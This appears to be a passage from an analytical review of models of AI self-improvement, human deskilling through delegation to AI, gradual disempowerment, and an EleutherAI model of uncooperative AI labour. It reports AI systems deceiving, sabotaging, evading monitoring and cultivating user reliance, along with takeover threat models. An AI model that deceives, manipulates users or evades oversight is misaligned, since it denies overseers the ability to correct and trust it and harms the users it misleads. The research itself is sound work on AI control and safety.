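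Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the test in the same terms as the exponent p above. They ask how much the rate of algorithmic improvement rises when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient, with human labour and computing power held constant. Growth slows if the rate rises by less than 1%, and is exponential if it rises by exactly 1%. If it rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates without any increase in labour or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

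Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the return to research 1. They also estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 raises the index by 6.5 points. Under these assumptions, the loop is strong enough only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025. Spread evenly over those points, the productivity gain is about 9% a point. They conclude that the loop isn't strong enough yet, although it seems to be getting stronger.

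Changing one input can reverse this conclusion. The same paper cites an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But according to the paper, the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, the estimate would fall to about 4%, which is below the threshold at either rate of efficiency growth. In a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

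AI companies have published several measurements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that each engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024. Anthropic added an automation index in September, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

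IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records and used Claude to study how the tasks were done and to rate them, so Claude was rating its own contribution. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the result the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and progress need not speed up in proportion to Claude's share if the slowest steps still depend on people.

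OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of which steps those are. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

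Uneven progress like this can produce a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI system that depends on two processes, where the total computing needed is the sum of what each process needs. If both start out needing the same amount and AI makes one ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises to 1.8 times its original level. Making that process a hundred times as efficient raises overall efficiency only to 1.98 times the original, and further gains in that process alone can't raise it past 2 times.

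The most thorough outside check came in November 2026. In August, Anthropic had said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold it had set, which was speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes how METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, and ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

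Anthropic has since written in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already meets it. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and hasn't seen the full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR also reported seeing no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up.

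These findings make it hard to argue that AI has little effect on the pace of AI research, at least at Anthropic, but they don't yet show a self-sustaining loop. The line of test scores Rodriguez describes became about twice as steep around October 2025. One bend means that progress sped up once, while a self-sustaining loop would keep making the line steeper even with the other inputs held constant. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could follow within a year depends on the acceleration compounding in this way.

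*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the pace of progress alone can't show whether AI improvement is self-amplifying. In its model, progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. If organisations share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single company is, and an investigation of one company would miss this. At the end of November, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* still described the future speed of automation as uncertain and noted that people continue to set research priorities and judge the results.

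### From capability to power

If AI capability does compound, the people who control the AI will benefit first. As long as they can redirect it or switch it off, their power counts as human, so x may stay high while a few companies or governments gain power relative to everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if the acceleration sustains itself, small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in power over the world.

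Davidson's Forethought essay considers an extreme case in which a single company outgrows the rest of the world. If the company started with a trillion dollars' worth of robots and factories that doubled every month, it would have 512 trillion dollars' worth after nine months, more than the roughly 400 trillion of productive capital everywhere else. Davidson thinks this is unlikely soon after AGI, when he expects a doubling time of about a year, but more plausible later, once the company's AI has improved further. Even then, humans as a group would lose power only if the company's owners lost control of its AI.

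In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates the claim that AI gains power from the claim that humans lose it, and asks what else would have to be true for one to lead to the other. A hospital that buys a much better diagnostic system gives AI a new ability, but its doctors can treat more patients and can still overrule the system. The doctors lose power only if the system starts to decide things they used to decide, or if they can no longer tell when to overrule it.

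For the same reason, a shrinking share of output doesn't necessarily mean a shrinking share of power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, pointed out to Davidson that the US economy is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the US can't dominate North Korea, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that a large enough technological lead would probably remove that ability eventually. Similarly, a human veto over AI, such as physical control of the electricity supply, could preserve much human power at a tiny share of output, but only while AI systems couldn't get around it.

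Which capabilities compound also matters. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than for economically useful abilities in general. AI could then become far better at writing algorithms while remaining mediocre at negotiating a treaty or running a ministry. Software skill can still do harm, since it includes breaking into computers, but it would shift power less than an equal gain in all abilities.

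Competition might transfer power to AI even if no AI system tried to take it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, asks in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* whether agents with good values can keep up in the long run with agents that care only about expanding. In the contest model, the answer depends on m. Mint reports that Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing to safety in one week of July 2026. Suppose that one of two equal developers does this, the other devotes none, and the safety work brings no competitive benefit. With m = 0.8, the careful developer's share settles at 42%. With m = 1, its odds halve about every 11 periods, and with m = 1.2, it loses nearly all of its share even faster. The same arithmetic applies to a company that insists on human approval for decisions its rivals leave to AI.

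So competition penalises restraint in this model, but the penalty is limited when decisiveness is low. A rule that binds every competitor equally removes the penalty. Safety work can also earn back its cost if customers avoid unreliable systems. Competitors can avoid the penalty by competing as hard as everyone else now and spending the gains on other goals later. Humans who compete by handing decisions to AI can do this only if they can later take those decisions back.

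## Adding human reliance on AI and loss of skill

In the models so far, AI gains power by winning contests or by growing faster. People may also hand tasks to AI simply because it does them well, and then lose the ability to do those tasks themselves. Models of this process usually track human skill, h, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the best possible performance), and reliance, r, which is the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The AI's skill, k, is measured on the same scale as h. The worked examples are again illustrations, not estimates.

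### When reliance follows performance

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Lingxiao Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi model a learner who faces a long run of similar tasks. Skill grows through practice on the tasks the learner keeps, and fades in proportion to the tasks the learner hands over:

rate of change of h = h(1 − h) × [(1 − r)(1 − h) − d r h]

Reliance rises when the AI performs better than the learner and falls when it performs worse:

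rate of change of r = v r(1 − r) × [(1 − h)² − (1 − k)²]

The two squares are the learner's expected error and the AI's. The number d sets how strongly unused skill fades, and v sets how quickly reliance responds. The paper's default values are d = 2, v = 3 and k = 0.5.

Suppose first that reliance can't change, perhaps because a school decides which exercises students do with AI. Skill then settles where practice balances forgetting, at (1 − r)/(1 − r + dr). A student who gives AI 20% of tasks ends with a skill of 0.67, and one who gives it half ends with 0.33, whatever skill they started with. A student who falls below that level has more to learn from each exercise and less to forget, so their skill recovers. A stable mixed state in the contest model corrects itself in much the same way.

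When reliance adapts, a slip in skill also makes the AI look better by comparison, so the student hands over more tasks, practises less and loses more skill. A student who pulls ahead of the AI relies on it less, practises more and improves further. The equilibrium in the middle is therefore a saddle point, and almost every student ends with full skill or none.

At the saddle, neither reliance nor skill changes. Reliance stops changing when the student and the AI are equally good, so h = k. Skill stops changing when (1 − r)(1 − h) = d r h, which gives r = (1 − k)/(1 − k + dk). With the default values, the saddle is at skill 0.5 and reliance 1/3. The basin boundary passes through it, so a student who starts with skill 0.5 ends with full skill if they initially hand over 30% of tasks, but with none if they initially hand over 36%.

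If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the saddle moves to skill 0.8 and reliance 1/9. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary never slopes downwards as skill increases, so at skill 0.5 it is now at a reliance of 1/9 or lower. The student who hands over 30%, who was safe with the weaker AI, now loses the skill. They also prove that better AI enlarges the low-skill basin, which comes to cover almost every starting point as k approaches 1.

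With better AI, the loss of skill also takes longer to show. A learner who starts out worse than the AI may do better with its help at first, but eventually does worse than they would have without it, though in the high-skill basin this gap later closes. Any advantage ends by the time the learner would have caught up with the AI unaided. For someone who starts at skill 0.4, catching up takes 0.7 units of the model's time if k is 0.5, 5.1 if k is 0.8 and 10.9 if k is 0.9. A school that judges AI by this term's marks could therefore conclude that it is helping when students' skills are already declining.

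One remedy is to make delegation slightly inconvenient. With a penalty of 0.21 per delegated task, in the same units as squared error, learners find an AI with skill 0.8 exactly as tempting as one with skill 0.5 without the penalty, and the boundary moves back to where it was. Huang and Vishnoi also consider learners who study the AI's answers. If learning this way is half as strong as forgetting and k is 0.8, the low-skill state rises from zero to 0.27, but two basins remain. They present the model as a qualitative description and haven't fitted it to data from real learners.

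### A threshold in AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, build a similar model and try to attach real numbers to it. Their equations are:

rate of change of h = α(h + ε)(1 − h)(1 − r) − β h r

rate of change of r = r(1 − r) × [γ(k − h) + δ r]

People learn at a rate α, and faster when they already have some skill. The relearning floor, ε, lets people with no skill start learning, for example through teaching. Unused skill fades at a rate β. Reliance rises when AI is better than people, with sensitivity γ, and when other people rely on AI, through social pressure δ.

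The state of full skill and no reliance is stable as long as k is below 1, while the state of no skill and full reliance is stable for every k. A saddle lies between them. When k reaches 1, the saddle merges with the skilled state, which leaves the state of no skill and full reliance as the only attractor.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people over 200 steps, and put the threshold much lower, at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when k was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 with k = 0.85, 0.16 with k = 0.90 and 0.05 with k = 0.95. The "enrichment paradox" of the title is that a better AI makes the combination of people and AI less stable, much as a richer food supply can destabilise populations of predators and prey.

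The two thresholds measure different things. At k = 1, the skilled state stops attracting even people who are very close to it. The 0.85 threshold seems to depend on where the simulated group starts as well as on how good the AI is. The group starts with skill near 0.8 and reliance near 0.1. With the paper's baseline rates and k = 0.85, the saddle is at skill 0.94 and reliance 0.09, so the group starts with less skill and more reliance than the saddle, which puts it in the dependent basin. Park and colleagues explain the gap between 0.85 and 1 by random fluctuations that push people across the boundary, but with these rates the group would slide into dependence without any noise. This comparison is rough, because the simulation also limits AI to 70% of tasks and switches it off in 5% of steps, and the equations include neither feature.

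To estimate k for real systems, Park and colleagues divide AI scores by expert human scores on four tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. They treat these values as upper bounds, since benchmarks may overstate real competence. An AI that matched the experts on all four tests would have k = 1, and under the equations, every profession would eventually lose its skills. But people also consider price, trust and legal responsibility when they decide what to delegate, so a ratio of test scores is a poor guide to how close a profession is to the threshold.

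Park and colleagues tested whether people can offset the loss of one skill by spending the time they save on another. When AI took over the first skill and people put all the freed time into the second, total skill rose slightly above the baseline. But both skills collapsed when AI became good at both.

### What the deskilling studies measured

The forgetting rates in *The enrichment paradox* come from four studies of people who had used AI or older automation. The table gives the figures as Park and colleagues report them. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous.

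| Skill | Loss used in the model | Exposure | Forgetting rate, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exam without AI | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 a session |
| Finding adenomas without AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 a week |
| Spatial memory of GPS users | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 a month |
| Airline pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 a month |

Only the adenoma figure measures a drop in performance over time. The detection rate of 19 experienced endoscopists fell by 21% in relative terms after they had worked with AI. The mathematics students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than students without it, but they may have failed to learn the material rather than forgotten it.

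The other two losses depend on conversions that are hard to justify. The navigation study found a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory, which Park and colleagues treat as consistent with a loss of about 30%. But a correlation measures how closely two things vary together, not the size of a decline. In the aviation study, 38% of pilots failed basic tasks, and this becomes a 38% loss of skill in the model. The failure rate doesn't measure how much skill was lost, because pilots who narrowly failed still have some skill and those who narrowly passed may have lost a good deal.

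Park and colleagues say the four rates span a factor of about 25, but they compare a rate per session with a rate per month. The endoscopists' rate is about 0.087 per month, more than 40 times the pilots' rate.

A bigger limitation is that each rate comes from a single observed change. A model with one adjustable rate can match any single change exactly, so the match is not evidence for the model, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The formula they use to calculate β also assumes a smooth exponential decline, which has no threshold and only one basin of attraction.

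They also fit the model to 102 national scores from PISA, an international school test, in 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model does better than simpler curves on a measure that penalises extra parameters. But school results change for many reasons, and the data include no country that lost a skill, gave up the technology and tried to recover. In the mathematics study, which comes closest to testing a remedy, a version of GPT-4 that gave hints without answers eliminated the drop in exam scores. This suggests that continued practice prevents the loss, but it doesn't show how hard recovery would be after a loss.

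Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) review the wider evidence in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* and conclude that irreversible decline caused by AI is still a modelling hypothesis. Most of the studies they discuss are short or correlational, and also don't establish that a decline persists once people stop using AI.

### How long would relearning take?

Park and colleagues describe the dependent state as near-absorbing. They write that recovery takes on the order of 1/(αε) steps, and that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. With their baseline values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, 1/(αε) is 2,000 steps, which is about the time they give for skill to rise from zero to 0.5.

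Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop using AI, r is 0 and the equation becomes:

rate of change of h = α(h + ε)(1 − h)

Integrating this from h = 0 to h = 0.5 gives a recovery time of

T = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε = 0.01, T is about 4.6/α, or 92 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. Learning speeds up as skill returns, because h appears in the learning term. The figure of 2,000 comes from assuming that the initial speed, αε = 0.0005 a step, never changes. Even at that speed, people would reach 0.5 in 1,000 steps.

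| Relearning floor, ε | Steps from 0 to 0.5 | 1/(αε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 138 | 20,000 |

Once the floor is low, making it ten times lower adds about 46 steps to recovery rather than making it ten times longer. A later part of *The enrichment paradox* gives recovery times of 28.0 for a floor of 0.25 and 77.8 for a floor of 0.01. The equation reproduces both times almost exactly if people start with a skill of 0.01 instead of zero, so the paper's own result contradicts its claim that recovery takes centuries.

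Losing the skill isn't much faster than regaining it, either. With the baseline forgetting rate of 0.03 and full reliance on AI, skill takes about 153 steps to fall from 0.99 to 0.01. Without AI, it takes about 168 steps to climb back, so on these numbers the loss is hardly irreversible.

A recovery time near 2,000 steps would need a different learning rule from the one in the paper. If learners depended on skilled teachers as well as on what they already know, (h + ε) would be squared in the learning term, and h would take about 2,030 steps to rise from 0 to 0.5. This rule might describe a craft that people can learn only from a living expert.

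The dependent state is still a trap in these equations, mainly because people continue to have an incentive to delegate. Suppose people with no skill cut their reliance to 50% while an AI with k = 0.9 is still available. With the baseline rates, reliance is back at 90% in about three steps, before they have learned anything noticeable. Reliance starts to fall without outside pressure only when people are better than the AI, and reaching that level from zero skill would take about 135 steps of practice without AI. Huang and Vishnoi's equations behave similarly. Skill recovers from any positive level without AI, but the low-skill state is an attractor when AI is available.

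The simulated policies fit this explanation. With k = 0.9, average skill ended at 0.16 under no policy, at 0.31 when people had to do 20% of tasks without AI, and at 0.53 when they had to do 40%. Park and colleagues emphasise that the 20% rule preserves 92% more skill than the baseline, but people under it still keep less than a third of full skill. Random AI failures also helped. When AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, skill ended at 0.35 instead of 0.13. The rules and the failures both preserve skill by making people practise when they would otherwise have delegated.

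### Why people keep delegating

In both models, reliance depends on how well the AI performs, and the AI does nothing to encourage it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) instead considers an AI that can only give advice but can choose advice that makes people depend on it. Reliance is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each round, reliance loses a fixed fraction of its value through disuse and gains a fraction of the remaining distance to 1. If the loss is 5% and the gain is 10%, reliance settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or two thirds.

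Oberman measures a person's power by the results they can guarantee whatever the AI advises. If the AI can recommend any action the person could have taken without it, relying on it more never increases this power and can reduce it. Oberman's model leaves out skill loss, so the person can lose power while staying just as skilled, like an excellent driver who has lost the habit of overruling the navigation system.

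An adviser rewarded for approval in each round has a reason to build up reliance if the relationship lasts long enough for the later gains to outweigh what it gives up at first. In Oberman's numerical example, the best strategy is just to answer if the session has 15 rounds, but to cultivate reliance first if it has 16. A safety test based on short sessions could therefore miss the behaviour. Oberman finds that regularly resetting the AI's memory can remove the incentive, but this doesn't undo the effects of advice people have already followed.

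Some evidence from real use suggests that people approve of interactions that may weaken their independence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It used Claude models to rate the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

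Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted in ways that didn't reflect their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may not return to say so. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

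In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. An adviser trained on approval might therefore learn to encourage reliance without anyone intending it. The share of risky conversations in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. They looked at single conversations, so they can't tell whether any individual became more reliant over time, as the models describe.

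Other people's choices can also keep reliance high. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which delegating to AI suits each individual but lowers shared standards of knowledge. Suppose ten colleagues use the same AI-written reports. Whoever checks a report loses 3 points in effort, and each of the ten, including the checker, gains 1. Nobody benefits from checking alone, because the checker loses 3 points and gains only 1, but if everyone checked one report, each would be 7 points better off. Hila argues that professional norms and institutional rules can solve the problem. That seems right for an office that can require checks, but the problem is harder to solve when the people who skip them work for a competitor.

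### From persons to institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that society as a whole could lose control through the same kind of delegation. They point out that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems can't run without people. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

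In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Firms produce what people want because people have wages to spend, and firms pay those wages because they need workers. If AI does the work, wages shrink and this link weakens. Skills may decline even earlier, since workers and employers have little reason to invest in training for a job they expect AI to take over.

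Like the ruler in Grossman's model of insurrection, a government that can fund itself from taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Culture has depended on people to make art and keep each other company, and AI could take over much of both. Even very brutal societies in the past needed people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that such societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A society run by AI might be able to neglect those needs without collapsing.

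They expect losses to spread from one system to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. As an illustration, suppose the human share in each of three systems (the economy, culture and the state) equals that system's own support plus 0.6 times the average share in the other two. If each has support of 0.32, all three shares are 0.80. If AI then takes over jobs and reduces the economy's own support by 0.20, the human share falls to 0.53 in the economy and to 0.68 in both culture and the state, although AI did not directly affect either of those. The three losses add up to 0.50, two and a half times the original loss.

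The losses in this calculation are reversible, because restoring the economy's support would restore all three shares. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that the loss could be effectively permanent. That would require people to also lose the means of repairing the damage. Voters could tax AI profits and share out the proceeds, but only while the state still responds to voters. The paper gives reasons to expect that this response would weaken, but doesn't estimate how fast, or whether people would act before it was too late.

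### What carries over to collective power

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. Sharma and colleagues, for example, don't count it as disempowerment when a person can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The skills that matter most for collective power are those people need to judge, overrule or replace AI, as in the example of the doctors and their diagnostic system. The deskilling studies are relevant to judging in one case, since an endoscopist who misses more adenomas when working alone is presumably also worse at noticing when the AI has missed one.

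Average skill also matters less for a society than for a person, because a country doesn't need every citizen to be able to fly an aircraft or run a power grid by hand. In Park and colleagues' simulation, some people keep their skills while the average falls. The equations treat everyone as identical and overstate the loss by 46% to 152%. A small group that practises regularly could take over in an emergency and teach others, so a society might relearn skills faster than one would expect from the averages. The group would add to human power only if it had the authority to take over.

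People can also lose power while keeping their skills. If AI does legal work more cheaply, lawyers may know as much law as ever, but nobody will need their agreement to get the work done. Requiring them to keep practicing their skills would preserve their knowledge but would not restore their bargaining power.

The incentive to delegate probably carries over most strongly to companies and countries. One person who wants to relearn a skill can put the AI away and accept worse results for a while. A company or country that does this loses ground to competitors that keep using AI, so each has a reason to wait for the others to go first. The recovery time of 92 steps assumes that all use of AI stops on the first day and doesn't resume. For a society, that requires an institution that can still order people to stop delegating and enforce the order.

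## A calibrated example: cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, so people who want to find and correct faults in new AI increasingly depend on help from older AI. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has modelled what happens if some of this AI labour works against them. Its *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), written mainly by David Johnston, gives every parameter a value, usually based on rough evidence, and simulates forward from today's conditions.

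The model's main variable is the uncooperative share, u, the fraction of AI systems' work on AI development that resists human oversight and passes that resistance on. Work counts as uncooperative if a mature audit, carried out later with better tools, would flag it as misbehaviour and it also tends to make successor systems behave the same way. EleutherAI counts by task rather than by system, so if a system misbehaves in this way in 5% of its tasks, 5% of its work is uncooperative and the rest is cooperative.

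The uncooperative share, u, is different from the AI share of power. If AI did nearly all development work but people still decided what it built, u would be near 0 and the human share of power could be near 1. People could also gradually lose power to AI that never resists oversight, a possibility EleutherAI leaves out of the model.

### The parts of the model

Cooperative and uncooperative AI labour each produce more of their own kind. The central estimate is that both reproduce equally well given the same resources. One reason is that new training methods inherit a lot from old ones, whatever their faults. Another is Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption that if one side finds a good way to turn resources into successors, the other can copy it.

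Leakage breaks this symmetry. Some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems because developers, whether human or AI, overlook something or don't understand what their training does. The model has no leakage in the other direction, since carelessness about oversight is unlikely to make the next system more cooperative.

People and cooperative AI also correct uncooperative work, but they can correct only the share they notice. That share is monitoring / (monitoring + evasion), where both quantities build up over time. People and cooperative AI add to monitoring. Uncooperative AI adds to evasion, which also grows without anyone trying to hide anything, because larger and more automated systems are harder to follow.

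The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, not in months, so a fast and a slow build-up of AI pass through the same shares in the same order but on different dates.

### A simplified version

The main result is easier to see with most of these parts removed. Suppose that AI does all the development work, both pools reproduce equally well, and people and cooperative AI always correct a fixed fraction O of uncooperative work, which then becomes cooperative. A fraction k of cooperative work leaks. (In the previous section, k stood for the AI's skill.) The uncooperative share of new work is then:

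(1 − O) × [k(1 − u) + u]

The first term in the square brackets is leakage and the second is reproduction. The system is at rest when new work has the same uncooperative share as existing work, so that the expression equals u. This happens when O u = k(1 − O)(1 − u), which gives:

u* = k(1 − O) / (O + k(1 − O))

Suppose 5 of 100 units of work are uncooperative, k = 0.05 and O = 0.3. The 95 cooperative units add 4.75 uncooperative ones and the 5 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, for a total of 9.75 uncooperative units. Correction removes 30% of these and leaves about 6.8, so the uncooperative share rises from 5%. It levels off at about 10%.

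The table gives the long-run share for other values of O. The last column uses EleutherAI's estimate of how quickly new AI work replaces old. The values of k and O are illustrative.

| Corrected fraction, O | Long-run uncooperative share | Doublings of AI labour needed to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 3.9 |
| 0 | 100% | 11.4 |

The worst outcomes take the longest to develop. Starting from 5%, the share reaches about 10% after five doublings with O = 0.3, 20% with O = 0.1 and 30% with no correction. A reader would not guess from these figures alone that the share has nearly stopped rising in the first case but will continue to 100% in the last.

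### Why the two extremes differ

If there is any leakage and correction is imperfect, a fully cooperative state is not a resting point. At u = 0, a fraction k(1 − O) of new work is still uncooperative, so the uncooperative share immediately starts to rise. Cooperation lasts in this model only if somebody keeps correcting, which matters for whether human control can ever be made permanent.

In the simplified formula, a fully uncooperative state isn't a resting point either, unless O is zero. This result depends on holding O constant, which assumes that correction continues even when no cooperative AI is left. In the full model, only people and cooperative AI do the monitoring. Human labour stays fixed while AI labour grows, so the human share shrinks towards zero. Without cooperative AI, there is eventually almost no correction, and uncooperative work reproduces itself.

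Suppose instead that the corrected fraction is proportional to the cooperative share, so that O = c(1 − u). Full uncooperativeness is now always a resting point, but it attracts the system unless c is larger than k. With c = 0.3 and k = 0.05, a cooperative share of 1% gains more from correction than it loses to leakage, and it grows until u is about 12%. With c = 0.04 and the same k, the cooperative share shrinks, and every starting point leads to full uncooperativeness.

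In the full model, whether full uncooperative dominance (u = 1) is stable depends on what correction does to the work it catches. A filter that blocks an output destroys the work, while retraining a system makes its future work cooperative. EleutherAI assumes that correction destroys 70% of the work it catches and redirects 30%. With its central values, the equations have an attractor at u = 1 and an unstable equilibrium at about u = 0.93, so a cooperative remnant much smaller than 7% would die out. If correction destroyed less than about two thirds of the work it catches, even a tiny remnant would grow back. Nobody has measured this fraction. EleutherAI reports that its published results barely depend on it, but the stability of full dominance does.

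### Where the 25% figure comes from

On the central estimates, the uncooperative share rises from 5% today to a plateau of about 25%. The 5% is based on published rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors found deception in about 4.8% of one model's production traffic and 1.6% of a later one's, and Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research runs. EleutherAI takes 2.5% as the observed rate and assumes that developers notice half of all misbehaviour, which makes the true rate 5%. The figure of half is a judgement within a range of 30% to 90%.

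The speed of correction comes from five of Anthropic's model cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months, while EleutherAI estimates that AI labour doubles about every five months. At these rates, developers in the model have fixed 56% of the misbehaviour they have noticed, or 28% of all misbehaviour.

Nobody has measured leakage, so EleutherAI assumes that today's share is roughly in balance and calculates the leakage rate that would keep it there, which is 6.2%. Any error in the estimate of how much misbehaviour developers notice therefore causes an error in the leakage rate. EleutherAI also assumes that the rate is the same for people and AI.

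With k = 0.062 and O fixed at 0.28, the simplified formula gives a long-run share of 14%. Most of the difference from 25% comes from evasion. At the plateau of the full equations, developers notice only about 34% of misbehaviour, and the corrected fraction has dropped from 28% to 19%. The rest of the difference comes from corrected work that is destroyed and so never joins the cooperative pool.

The share is only 5% today because people still supply about five times as much development labour as AI, which limits the effect of what uncooperative AI passes on to its successors. That effect grows as AI labour grows, even if people and cooperative AI leak at the same rate. EleutherAI therefore predicts that the trend in observed misbehaviour will bend upwards if nobody puts more effort into detecting and fixing it.

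EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* warns in its plain-language summary that small changes lead to full takeover. In the equations, the plateau disappears when leakage from cooperative AI rises from 6.2% to about 8%, and the share then climbs to 100%.

### What would keep the share under 10%

EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. It changed one thing at a time to see what would keep the long-run share below 10%.

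| What changes | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | About half the central estimate |
| Reproduction of uncooperative work | Less than 0.7 times as effective as cooperative work |
| Monitoring, relative to investment in AI development | About 3 times as much |
| Speed of fixing known problems | About 6 times as fast |

The first two changes would mostly be good luck, while developers could choose to make the other two. Even extremely fast fixing, on its own, leaves the share at about 8%, because people can't fix problems they haven't noticed. Changing only today's uncooperative share, human leakage or human skill at monitoring doesn't help, since the system settles at the same level whatever happens at the start.

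EleutherAI concludes that investment in safety needs to be roughly three times its present level. That figure depends heavily on the leakage estimate. If leakage were half as large, no extra investment would be needed to stay below the threshold.

Some AI company leaders want to intervene at the step where one AI helps build the next. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop its successor. In EleutherAI's model, a delay alone would change only the dates. The pause would lower the uncooperative share if people kept improving monitoring and fixing known problems during it, because they would then do more of both for each doubling of AI labour.

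### How fast failure comes, and whether anyone would see it

On the central path, AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years after that crossover, and takes more than five years from the crossover to pass 20%. Nothing special happens at the crossover, and the model contains no other single moment at which humans hand over control, so developers can't just prepare for one moment and then stop managing the problem.

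EleutherAI also ran the model many times with seven parameters drawn at random from ranges it considered plausible. In 35% of the runs, the share stayed below 10% in the long run. Most of the others failed faster than the central path. Among runs that ended above 20%, half passed 20% within about 1.4 years of AI overtaking human labour, and a quarter passed it within five months.

The 35% is a share of sampled runs, so it depends on the ranges sampled, just as the earlier percentages depend on the 35 × 35 grid of starting points. For example, EleutherAI lets uncooperative work reproduce between 0.85 and 1.35 times as well as cooperative work. The average of that range is 1.10, so the typical run gives uncooperative AI an advantage that the central estimate doesn't.

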